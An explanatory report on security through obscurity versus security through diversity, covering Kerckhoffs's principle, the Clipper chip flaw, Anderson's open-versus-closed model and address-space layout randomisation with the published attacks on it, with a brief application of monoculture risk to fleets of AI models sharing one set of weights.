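# Security through obscurity and security through diversity, and what they imply for deploying AI

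## What do security through obscurity and security through diversity mean?

Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design or implementation to protect it. Security through diversity means making systems or components differ, so that one flaw or attack does not defeat all of them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws, and both practices are ways of coping with that difficulty.

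Suppose a company runs the same program on a thousand servers and keeps the program's design secret. A second company also has a thousand servers, but it runs ten different programs, each on a hundred of them, and lets anyone read how all ten work. An attacker targeting the first company must probe the servers from outside or bribe someone who has seen the code. That may take a long time, but once they find a flaw, it lets them into all thousand servers. An attacker targeting the second company can study the designs and has ten programs to search, so they will probably find a flaw sooner. That flaw lets them into only a hundred servers, provided the ten programs really do differ at the point where it lies.

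### Keys, copies and variants

A key is a small secret, such as a password, that belongs to one user or machine and that its owner can replace without redesigning the system. One advantage of a key is that anyone can calculate how hard it is to guess. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that a password of four letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Trying them all would take a person at a terminal a long time, but a computer that tries a million a second would finish in less than half a second. Nobody can do the same calculation for a secret design. Ed Felten pointed out in a 2008 comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from the information security research centre CERIAS, that we can calculate the exact odds that an adversary will guess a random key, but not the odds that they will guess which algorithm is in use.

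A monoculture, like the first company's, is a population in which most members run the same software or model and so share its flaws. Variants are versions that do the same job but are built or laid out differently. The second company has ten of them.

Redundancy means having more components than the job needs, so that work continues when one fails. People easily confuse it with diversity, because both involve having several of something. A second copy of the same server adds redundancy but no diversity. It helps if a power supply burns out, since two rarely burn out at the same time, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the program, because both copies have the flaw.

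How much a spare is worth therefore depends on whether it tends to fail on the same occasions as the original. Failures are independent if the failure of one component makes failure of another neither more nor less likely. They are correlated if the components fail on the same occasion more often than independence would predict. Take two components, A and B, each of which fails on 1% of occasions, in a system that goes down only when both fail. Then

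P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the failures are independent, the last term is still 1%, and the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If A and B are identical programs that receive the same input, B fails whenever A does, so the last term is 100%, the product is 1%, and the second component adds no protection. If B failed on a fifth of the occasions on which A failed, both would fail 0.2% of the time, which is a fifth of the rate for a single component but twenty times the rate for independent failures. Estimating the last term requires observing how often A and B fail together, because it can't be calculated from their individual failure rates alone.

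The 1% figure also describes ordinary use, in which bad inputs turn up by chance. An attacker who has found a bad input sends it to every machine on purpose, so a flaw that normal traffic would trigger once a year can bring down every identical copy in an afternoon.

### From locks to open design

One early public dispute over secret designs was about locks. At the time of the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, Alfred Charles Hobbs, who represented the American lock-maker Day & Newell, tried to pick two British locks reputed to be unpickable. According to *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), he opened Chubb's "detector" lock within thirty minutes, though Chubb contested the result, and Bramah's "challenge" lock after fifty-one hours. Bramah had displayed that lock in its shop window for decades and offered two hundred guineas to anyone who could devise an instrument to pick it.

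Some people objected that such demonstrations taught burglars their trade. In 1853 Hobbs and Dodd replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and had understood lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. They argued that dishonest people would be the first to exploit a weak lock, so silence would keep only the owner from knowing about the weakness. People usually credit the line about rogues to Hobbs, but according to the book's preface, George Dodd compiled the text, Charles Tomlinson revised it and Hobbs corrected the printed sheets.

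Hobbs also sold his own locks. In 1854 Chubb's foreman, John Goater, publicly picked one, and Hobbs answered that it was a cheap model whose flaw he had already disclosed and fixed. Churchill concludes that the contests improved lock design less than many firms and observers had hoped. The episode is therefore better evidence that makers' claims were unreliable than that exposing flaws led makers to fix them.

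Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, took up the question for ciphers. In January 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a military system:

1. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
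4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second requirement now carries his name. He used "secrecy" to mean secrecy about the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, and expressly left out the key. His reason was practical and, he said, did not depend on suspecting anyone of treachery. If too many people held such a secret, any engagement in which one of them took part could expose it. He condemned the code dictionary that the French army was then using on that ground alone. He intended the six requirements for a system that commanders would use among themselves for an unlimited time and could not change whenever they liked. He accepted that a great many ingenious schemes would do for a passing exchange of letters between a few people.

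Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, put the idea most briefly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Cryptographers call this Shannon's maxim. It means that the enemy knows every transformation the cipher can perform and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon considered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and gave two answers. One was that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because a sender must expect the enemy to learn the system eventually.

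Shannon's other answer was to count uncertainty about the system as part of the key. A codebreaker who does not know which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as one part of the key and the cipher's own key as the other. Hiding the type then adds less security than lengthening the key slightly. If the three types are equally likely and have equally many keys, hiding the type multiplies the possibilities by three, whereas adding one random letter to the key multiplies them by twenty-six. This calculation does not cover a wholly new design, because the enemy cannot assign it a probability. For that case, Shannon fell back on the expectation that the enemy would eventually learn the design.

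In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers as "open design", one of eight principles for building protection into a system. They wrote that protection should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, not on the ignorance of attackers. Many reviewers could then examine the mechanism without compromising the safeguards, and a sceptical user could check that the system was adequate before relying on it. They added that keeping a widely distributed system secret is not realistic.

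Another principle on their list, "least common mechanism", comes closer to diversity. Designers should minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on. If a new function could go either in the supervisor, the central program that serves everyone, or in a library procedure, they should choose the library. A user who distrusts the procedure can then substitute another and avoid harm from any mistake in it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to let users opt out, not to make machines differ deliberately, but both approaches address the worry about a mistake that everyone shares. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

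### What follows from Kerckhoffs's principle, and what does not

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, writes that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should consider everything else public knowledge. A designer applies the principle by assuming that the attacker has the full plans and asking whether the system would still be secure.

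A system can pass that test even if its owner keeps the design secret. The principle does not require anyone to publish a design, and it does not imply that publishing one makes it safer. Publishing a weak cipher leaves it just as weak and lets more people see how to break it. Publication improves a design only if competent people read it and report the flaws they find, and someone then repairs them, which does not always happen. Kerckhoffs wanted more openness than the principle demands. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, and he thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer blunders with their own. A person can accept the principle without accepting these further arguments.

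The third requirement, that the key be replaceable, is important here, but Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget it and how it works together with the second. If a manufacturer builds the same short secret number into every device it sells, it may well call that number a key. But the number belongs to no one user, and if somebody extracts it from a single device, the manufacturer has to change all of them. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the number therefore counts as part of the design. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a place where a system may break, so a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to replace them easily.

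Kerckhoffs's principle also does not specify how many machines should share a design. A thousand servers could satisfy it by running the same excellent, published program, each with its own key, but one mistake in that program could still make all of them vulnerable.

### Two separate questions

Obscurity limits what an attacker knows, while diversity limits how much an attacker gains from one successful attack. The two companies at the start differed in both, but only the difference in diversity affected how many servers one flaw would expose. That number would still be a thousand if the first company published its single design, and a hundred if the second hid its ten designs.

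Suppose, for illustration, that each program, whether secret or public, has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker will find this year, independently of the others. If all thousand servers run one program, the company has a 10% chance of losing them all and loses 100 on average. If the servers are split evenly among ten programs, the average loss is still 100, but the chance of losing at least some servers rises to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while the chance of losing all thousand falls to one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). Diversity therefore makes total loss much rarer but smaller losses more frequent. This helps a company that can carry on with nine hundred servers, but it hurts a company whose every server holds the same customer records, because a single break-in exposes them all. Security researchers have argued for years over which case is typical.

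A company can combine the two defences. It might publish all ten designs and keep secret only which server runs which, so that an attacker who can exploit a flaw in one design still has to find the servers that run it.

Obscurity and diversity can also undermine each other. A customer who buys from two suppliers that keep their designs secret cannot tell whether both products contain the same bought-in component, and may pay for two variants that share a flaw. A secret design also makes it hard for outsiders to write a compatible alternative. Keeping ten designs secret means trusting more people with secrets, which was the weakness Kerckhoffs saw in the code dictionary.

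These terms apply to AI models with little adjustment. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A company that offers a model typically loads the same weights onto many machines and runs many copies at once for different customers or tasks. All the running copies of one or more models in a deployment make up a fleet. A fleet that runs one set of weights is an unusually pure monoculture, because every copy has exactly the same learned numbers. The copies do not all fail at the same moment, because they receive different inputs and chance often affects their answers. But an input that reliably defeats one copy will reliably defeat the others under the same instructions and settings. If the company keeps the weights secret, they make a poor key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because they are very large, every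 copy shares them, and replacing them means switching to a different model.

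## When does hiding a design protect a system?

Kerckhoffs's principle does not settle whether a designer should keep the plans secret as an extra protection, and security researchers disagree about it.

### The case against a secret design

A secret design has the same weakness as a secret number that a manufacturer builds into every device. Anyone who extracts it from one unit has it for all of them, and changing it means replacing the units already in use. A user's own key has neither problem. In his CERIAS essay, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford calls a cipher that depends on a secret algorithm "brittle", a word he borrows from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Once somebody discovers the algorithm, little or no protection remains. If the discoverer keeps quiet, they can go on exploiting it while the owner still believes the secret is safe.

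A program is also harder to hide than a key, although a computer stores both as strings of bits. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Dusko Pavlovic (2011) explains that encrypting a file only requires making it unreadable without the key, whereas disguising a program requires making it unreadable while keeping it working. Cryptographers have proved that some programs cannot do their job without disclosing their original code. In Pavlovic's example, film companies encrypted DVDs to prevent copying but had to put the key on every disc so that players could play it. The protection therefore depended on hiding where the key was, and reverse engineers found it.

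Secrecy also keeps reviewers away. Banks used special processors to protect the PINs that customers type into cash machines, and for years few people outside the payment industry looked at how these worked. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Some of the manuals had been online all along, so a lack of outside interest had protected the processors at least as much as secrecy had.

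### The flaw in the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let investigators with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed its cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. Each call had its own session key, and each chip had a permanent key of which the government held a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained

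- the chip's serial number (32 bits),
- the session key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits), and
- a checksum, a short number calculated from other data so that the receiver can detect a wrong block (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all the devices shared. Investigators who intercepted the block could decrypt it, look up the serial number, obtain the chip's permanent key and recover the session key. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid block.

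Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, worked out how the receiving chip checked that a block was valid, although he had not seen the classified design (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). The NSA had given him sample cards that contained a related chip and plugged into an ordinary computer. When he sent blocks to a card, it rejected a block if he had changed a single bit or reused the block from an earlier session. But a receiving chip had nothing to compare the sender's serial number or permanent key against, so it had to rely on the checksum, which has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values.

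A sender could therefore try blocks on their own chip until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts, and send that block with the call. The other chip would accept it and the call would go ahead, encrypted with Skipjack, but investigators who opened the block would find no usable session key. The block's three parts filled its 128 bits exactly, so the NSA could not have lengthened the checksum without changing the format that every chip used.

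Blaze's attack defeated the wiretap access but left the cipher intact. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that key escrow, or depositing keys with the government, still met its basic design objective. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a sounder mechanism, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. Still, the case shows that a person who holds the product can find a weakness in a classified design by experiment. Access to the cards helped, because without them Blaze would have had to remove a Clipper chip from a telephone device, work out what its pins did and build his own interface to it.

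### What secrecy can buy

Spafford helped popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" in talks from 1990 and in *Practical Unix Security*, his 1991 book with Simson Garfinkel. In the CERIAS essay he takes some of the blame for how people now use it. The slogan arguably comes from a rule about ciphers. A limited form of it applies to operating systems, where a system is brittle if its security depends entirely or mainly on nobody learning of a flaw. People then stretched the slogan to mean that secrecy adds no security at all, which Spafford rejects.

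His first reason is that secrecy raises the attacker's work factor, the effort a successful attack takes. His second is that secrecy can expose the attacker. An intruder who does not know which of two hundred machines holds the payroll has to try many of them, and each attempt gives the owner a chance to notice.

Spafford also argues that most systems already depend on obscurity, and that it works because a flaw does no harm until a potential attacker learns of it. This argument is weaker, because nobody is keeping an undiscovered flaw secret, and published programs contain such flaws too. It supports hiding a design only if hiding it delays attackers more than it delays the people who would repair the flaw. Garfinkel suggests one way it might. In a comment on the essay, he says that obscure code is often the difference between a crash and a remote exploit, in which an attacker takes control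 of the machine from elsewhere.

Researchers have measured the value of delay in a related practice, withholding the details of a flaw until the vendor can respond. In an article for the London School of Economics, they describe comparing this with immediate publication, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. After immediate publication, attacks started sooner and reached more targets, but they also ended sooner. Withholding the details gave firms time to prepare, but the total number of attacks was about the same. A hidden design might behave differently, because its owner has no particular flaw to fix while the secret lasts.

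Spafford concludes that a system's owners can use secrecy, but should not make it their primary protection or try to suppress news of a flaw indefinitely. They should build several layers of defence, so that the system can tolerate a known flaw until someone repairs it.

### Why open and closed systems might be equally secure

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that under standard assumptions about testing, hiding a design makes no difference in the long run. He called a system closed if its flaws are harder to find, whatever the reason.

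His argument uses a reliability-growth model, which describes how software improves as testers find and remove bugs. Suppose that a random test triggers bug *i* with probability Eᵢ. The probability that the bug is still undiscovered after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt), so the chance that the next test triggers it is Eᵢe^(−Eᵢt). Adding this up over all the bugs gives the failure rate:

failure rate = Σ Eᵢe^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

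where K depends on the initial quality of the code. After t tests, the common bugs have mostly gone and the very rare ones hardly ever show up. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from bugs that about one test in t would trigger. The sum stays close to K/t if bugs of every degree of rarity are about equally plentiful, with as many that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. Reliability then grows slowly, and halving the failure rate takes twice as much testing.

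Suppose K is 10 and defenders have tested an open program for 10,000 hours, at one test per hour. An attacker who starts looking at that point finds bugs at a rate of 10/10,000, or one every 1,000 hours. If the maker could hide the source code from attackers alone, and this made bugs five times harder to find, the attacker would need 5,000 hours per bug.

But suppose the defenders also had to test without the source code. Their 10,000 hours would then have been worth only 2,000, and more bugs would remain. Someone with the source would find one every 200 hours (2,000/10). The attacker does not have the source and works five times more slowly, so the attacker again needs 1,000 hours. If secrecy makes bugs λ times harder to find for everyone, then

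failure rate = (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

and λ cancels.

Secrecy doesn't slow a vendor's own staff, who can read the source code, but Anderson argues that their work soon becomes a small part of all testing. A large product might have dozens of paid testers with the source and tens of thousands of outside testers without it. Even if λ were 100, thirty thousand outsiders would do as much as three hundred insiders. This argument requires many outside testers. If a maker does nearly all its testing in-house with access to the source, secrecy slows attackers much more than defenders, and most of the fivefold advantage remains.

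The cancellation also requires that there are many bugs, that they are independent, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson intended the result as a way of finding out which departures from these conditions matter, and he lists many. Several favour secrecy, at least for a time:

- Repairs are slow. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time that someone reported them, and customers put off updates that might stop their systems working.
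- When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can simply read open code to see where it applies, but has to construct tests to find out whether it works on a closed program.
- Source code shows an attacker which parts are new, and most bugs are in new code.
- Outside testers with the source find more bugs early on, so the vendor has to pay for more repairs to reach the same reliability.

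Other factors favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their work may write it more carefully, which lowers K, and users of open products may be better at reporting faults. Vendors of closed products often have reasons to keep quiet about faults. Anderson's team once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame. Bugs may also be related, so that finding one helps people find others. The first published attacks on the bank processors led people to many more.

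Attackers have an advantage whether the design is open or closed, because they need to find only one bug. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each appearing once in a billion hours. An attacker finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has about one chance in a thousand of having removed that bug.

Anderson had little evidence. Windows and GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users and so, in the simple model, far more testing. He inferred that differences in code quality and in the effectiveness of testing explained the similar counts. This is consistent with his framework but does not test it, because K and the effectiveness of testing can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

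### Who chooses to look

Anderson's model leaves out why people search for flaws in the first place. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, a preprint, model that choice. Their simplest version has two hackers and two systems, one open and one closed, that are otherwise identical. A good hacker reports a flaw and a bad one exploits or sells it. Examining the open system costs nothing and examining the closed one costs k. The first to find a flaw gains a reward V, which is larger for bad hackers because crime usually pays better than reporting. A hacker chooses the closed system only if

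V × (chance of winning at the closed system − chance of winning at the open system) > k.

If k is 1, a bad hacker with a reward of 10 will choose the closed system when the chance of winning there is more than 10 percentage points higher than in the open system. A good hacker with a reward of 2 needs a difference of more than 50 points. The closed system therefore attracts relatively more bad hackers, so someone who finds a flaw in it is more likely to be bad than someone who finds a flaw in the open system.

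Secrecy can still work in this model if it takes enough effort to overcome. When k is more than half of a bad hacker's reward, both hackers may ignore the closed system. In larger versions with many hackers and varied rewards, Park and Park prove that a bad hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one, provided that there are enough hackers and that bad ones are more likely than good ones to have very high rewards. They also assume that at least some good hackers can examine open systems without effort, and they acknowledge that the proof does not automatically extend to a world where everyone must make a little effort. Since reading unfamiliar code takes time, that is a serious limitation, although they argue that people often find flaws by accident. The model also covers only who finds a flaw first, so it does not measure the delay that Spafford values.

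### When attackers can try again

Secrecy lasts longer in some settings than in others. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) set the computer-security slogan beside the military one, "loose lips sink ships", and asked how disclosure could both help and harm security. His model compares the conditions behind the two slogans. According to *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review on the security blog Shostack + Friends, the model rates factors as high or low rather than numerically. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire's earlier draft also distinguishes first attacks from repeated ones and considers whether attackers communicate.

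On this account, hiding a museum's alarm is a good use of secrecy because a burglar may get only one attempt, and if the alarm works, the police arrive before the burglar can use or pass on what the attempt revealed. Secrecy is a poor defense for a program that anyone can buy, because an attacker can run it at home, try a million inputs overnight unnoticed, and post the results for others. Repeated attempts will gradually reveal the program's workings, however well the maker hid them.

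Disclosure also has to help defenders. When a software flaw is published, thousands of administrators can install a repair or switch off the affected feature, but publishing a patrol route doesn't help the sentries, who already know it. Even in software, the benefit depends on how quickly repairs arrive. Park and Park report that developers are struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI tools now find, and until they catch up, some published flaws will help attackers before they help defenders.

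The main practical difficulty is measuring L. In his reply to Shostack, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate and said that surveillance was the one clear case, because an eavesdropper depends entirely on keeping sources and methods secret. He also conceded that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers need only a rough idea and can keep trying until something works. The security specialist Dave Aitel rejected Swire's view that computer and physical security need not differ, because you know if someone stole your chair today but may not know if someone hacked you. This makes the model harder to apply to computers, since an owner who does not notice attacks cannot count them or judge what the attackers learned.

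### The attacker's ignorance as a resource

Pavlovic makes a more ambitious case for obscurity, using game theory's distinction between a player's secrets, such as the cards in their hand, and their type, which covers their preferences and habits. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders assume that the enemy knows their type (the system's design) and lacks only their secret (the key). Pavlovic argues that real attackers and defenders are each uncertain of the other's type, so both can gain by studying the opponent and hiding their own methods.

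He illustrates this with a game in which an attacker and a defender hold separate territories on a map, with equally long borders and equally strong forces. The defender also holds an asset that needs a certain area of land, and the attacker tries to shrink the defender's territory below that size. Each player can see the opponent's next move at any point on a straight line between two points of their own territory.

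If the defender pulls the territory into a compact disc and pushes back wherever the attacker pushes, the attacker can surround it. The attacker then sees every weak point, while the defender learns of each push only when the border moves. The defender does better by deliberately giving up a little land. When the attacker advances into the dent, its forces come between two parts of the defender's territory, where the defender can see them. By repeating this move, the defender learns enough to surround the attacker and, in Pavlovic's account, eventually wins. Pavlovic calls this a toy model, and it requires that the defender has land to spare and that the attacker takes every bait. Security engineers do something similar with a honeypot, a decoy machine that they set up to watch intruders. The model supports hiding which machines are decoys much better than it supports hiding how a product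 works.

In his other proposal, Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the code, because reverse engineering is usually easy, but still has to devise an attack. Cryptographers measure the computation needed to run an attack, whereas Pavlovic measures the computation needed to discover one, which he calls the attack's logical complexity. To define it, he considers the shortest programs that turn a description of the system into the attack, and takes the running time of the fastest one. A system is logically secure if this time is long for every attack.

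As an example, he imagines a cipher that no one could break without proving that P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, so a way of breaking the cipher may well exist, and it might be easy to run. But finding it would mean solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades and that carries a million-dollar prize.

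Pavlovic does not show how to build such a cipher, and he leaves important parts of the definition to future work. Even if someone built one, its protection would be brittle in Spafford's sense, because once one person discovers the attack, they can share it with everyone else. How hard an attack is to discover also depends on the tools available. Park and Park note that AI lets a wider range of people find vulnerabilities, which reduces the protection a defender gets from attackers' limited skill.

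### Four questions to ask about a secret

Whether a secret is worth relying on depends on who shares it, how it can leak, how quickly its owner can change it, and what protection remains after it leaks. The table applies these questions to five secrets.

| Secret | Who shares it? | How can it leak? | How fast can the owner change it? | What remains afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's password | One user and the system that checks it | Guessing or theft | Minutes | Every other account |
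| Which machine is a decoy | A few defenders in one organisation | An intruder recognises it | Hours or days | The ordinary defences |
| Details of an unrepaired flaw | The finder and the vendor | Someone else finds it, or a person talks | When the repair is ready and users install it | Whatever other layers the system has |
| How a DVD hides its key | Every disc and player | One person takes a player apart | Only with new discs and players | Lawsuits against copiers |
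| How Clipper checked its access block | Every chip | Experiments with one card | Only with new chips | The cipher, but no reliable wiretap access |

The most important question is what still protects the system if the secret gets out. A company that hides its decoys loses some warning time, but its ordinary defences still work. The DVD companies had little other protection, because the cipher was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a disc could find the key within 18 seconds by trying every possibility.

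An owner can sometimes protect a system better without publishing anything, by replacing a secret that all machines share with a different secret for each machine. Randomised memory layout attempts this by having each computer arrange its programs differently in memory.

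## What does randomising each machine add?

Randomised memory layout is one form of automated diversity, in which a tool gives each machine's copy of a program a different internal arrangement without changing what the program does. A company with a thousand servers could write one program and have a tool produce a slightly different variant for every server, instead of having several teams write several programs.

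### Making arbitrary choices at random

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, argued that computers are far more alike than they need to be. Identical copies are cheaper to make and easier to debug, but much of the sameness serves no purpose. A programming language defines what a program must do but leaves open many details, such as where in memory to put a variable. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, usually settles those details the same way every time, and Forrest and colleagues wanted it to settle them at random instead.

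They listed many changes a tool could make, such as inserting instructions that do nothing, reordering instructions that don't depend on each other, moving variables or renaming system files. They expected changes to cost least if the computer made them while loading the program, more if the compiler made them, and most if developers had to write several versions by hand.

Their test case was the buffer overflow, then a very common form of attack. A program sets aside a fixed block of memory, called a buffer, for some input but does not check that the input fits, so input that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory. The return address, where the processor continues when the current function finishes, is stored close to the buffer. If an attacker overwrites it with an address of their choosing, the processor continues there instead. To do this, the attacker must know how far the return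 address is from the buffer, and the address of the code they want to run.

Forrest and colleagues randomised the distance. Their modified compiler added between 8 and 64 bytes, in steps of 8, to any request for more than 16 bytes on the stack, the memory area that holds buffers and return addresses. A published attack on the Linux printing program then failed because it no longer overwrote the return address. The change had a negligible effect on running time in the two programs they timed. But this was one attack on one program, and an attacker could try all eight amounts of padding quite quickly. The attacker could also still get the second piece of information, because Linux kept a copy of the attacker's input at a highly predictable address.

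### Moving memory and scrambling instructions

Address-space layout randomisation, or ASLR, hides that second piece of information. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the Linux security project PaX coined the term and published the first implementation in July 2001. It works as follows:

1. When a program starts, the operating system picks a random number for each of three memory areas. One holds the program and its data, one holds shared libraries, and one is the stack.
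2. It shifts the starting address of each area by that area's number. Everything inside an area keeps its order, so the program runs as before.
3. An attacker who sends the processor to the usual address of some piece of code now sends it to the wrong place, and the program normally crashes.

The position of the libraries is especially important. Many systems do not execute anything in memory that a program can write to, which prevents attackers from running their own instructions. Attackers responded by redirecting the processor to code already in memory, often in libc, the standard library that every Unix program loads. This "return-to-libc" attack still requires the address of a library function.

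Instruction-set randomisation is another defence against instructions supplied by an attacker. A tool scrambles the program's instructions with a random key, and the computer unscrambles each one just before running it. If an attacker inserts ordinary instructions without knowing the key, unscrambling turns them into nonsense. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, point out that this does nothing against return-to-libc, because that attack uses the library's own instructions, which unscramble correctly.

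### A public method with a key for each machine

Automated diversity combines the two ideas in this report's title. The design of ASLR is public, and the attacker lacks only the random numbers. These numbers apply to one running program on one machine, the owner can replace them by restarting the program, and anyone can calculate how hard they are to guess. The layout therefore works as a key, and the method satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

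Forrest and colleagues agreed that people were right to distrust secret algorithms, but described random layouts as a new level of automatically generated "secrets". Normal code does not depend on these secrets, but an attacker must find them out. In *The Cracker Patch Choice*, Cowan, Hinton and colleagues likewise wrote that the usual objection to a secret design is that it is hard to change, and that this does not apply to a system that keeps generating new secrets.

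A layout is a worse key than a good password, though. The computer's memory limits how many positions are available, so the key is short. The program also has to use its real addresses while it runs, so a second bug might reveal them, whereas a login system can avoid storing the password itself.

Cowan and colleagues had a broader objection. Useful randomisation must break an assumption that attackers rely on but legitimate programs don't. They suspected that a designer who knew enough to do this could usually forbid the dangerous behaviour outright, and more simply. Their own tool, StackGuard, checks for damage to the return address before the program uses it, which blocks an attack that random padding only makes harder. They still saw a use for randomisation where a prohibition would force everyone to change their software.

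### How many guesses an attacker needs

If a layout has n bits of randomness, there are 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Suppose first that the layout stays fixed while the attacker guesses. The attacker can try each possibility once, and the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between. The average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ) / 2ⁿ = (2ⁿ + 1) / 2 ≈ 2ⁿ⁻¹.

If the layout changes after every failed guess, the attacker can't use failures to rule out layouts. Each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right, so the attacker needs 2ⁿ guesses on average, twice as many as with a fixed layout. For 16 bits, the average rises from 32,768 to 65,536. One extra bit would also double the average. Shacham and colleagues concluded that designers should concentrate on adding bits, since changing the layout more often gains at most that much against guessing.

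An attacker facing a fixed 16-bit layout is certain to find it within 65,536 guesses. If the layout changes after every guess, the PaX design document gives the chance of success within x guesses as 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ˣ, where n is the number of random bits. For 16 bits, that chance is only 63% after 65,536 guesses, so an unlucky attacker could need many more.

A program's memory layout often stays fixed during an attack. A web server such as Apache handles connections in child processes, which are copies of the parent process and share its layout. When an attacker's wrong guess about the layout crashes one child, the parent creates another with the same layout, so the attacker can rule out that guess.

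Randomisation looks better across a whole population. Shmatikov's *Address Space Layout Randomization* notes that in 2003 the Slammer worm infected 75,000 database servers with the same code on every machine. If a million machines have the same flaw and 16 bits of randomness each, an attack with one fixed guess at the address will work on about 1,000,000 / 65,536, or 15, of them. Without randomisation it would work on all of them. This is a large gain for the owners as a group, but an attacker who needs only one machine, no matter which, will almost certainly get one, and an attacker who wants a particular machine can keep guessing.

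### Guessing a layout in 216 seconds

Shacham and colleagues tested how long such guessing takes. They ran Apache on a 32-bit Linux machine with PaX, which gave the libraries 16 bits of randomness. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. They then attacked it in two steps from another computer on a fast local network.

In the first step, the attacking program guessed the address of a libc function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the child process and closed the connection at once, while a right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Since ASLR had moved the library as one block, the attackers could work out the address of every other function in it from the address of this one. In the second step, they used the same overflow to call a function that runs any command it is given.

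Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. It required at most about 12.8 megabytes of traffic. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines, this kind of randomisation slowed worms only slightly.

A critic who signed as Brad objected on the Dailydave mailing list that the test conditions were unrealistically favourable to the attacker. Apache was configured to allow 150 simultaneous connections, and other server programs would not behave the same way. This is a fair criticism of the 216-second figure, since the number of child processes limited the speed of the attack, but it does not affect the number of guesses needed. Even at one guess a second, the attack would take about nine hours on average.

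The PaX design document had recommended pairing ASLR with something that detects crashes and reacts, because nearly every wrong guess causes a crash. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in under four minutes. If the detector shut the server down automatically, anyone who could crash the server could keep it offline. If the detector reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute and succeed in about two and a half days. Blocking the attacker's network address would not help against someone who controlled thousands of computers and used each one once.

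### Longer addresses and leaked ones

Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to move to 64-bit machines, which they expected to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation. At the speed of their test, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years on average.

Operating systems have used fewer bits than that. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists 28 bits for shared libraries on 64-bit Linux, 19 on Windows 10 and 16 on macOS. At the 2004 speed, 28 bits would last about ten days and 19 bits about half an hour. *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's weaknesses on 32- and 64-bit systems* (Marco, 2016) also gives 28 bits for 64-bit Linux, but only 8 for 32-bit Linux, which an attacker could guess in less than a second. An experiment on 64-bit Ubuntu in *The Predictable Unpredictable* found fewer than 28, about 16 to 19 bits across the memory areas it examined.

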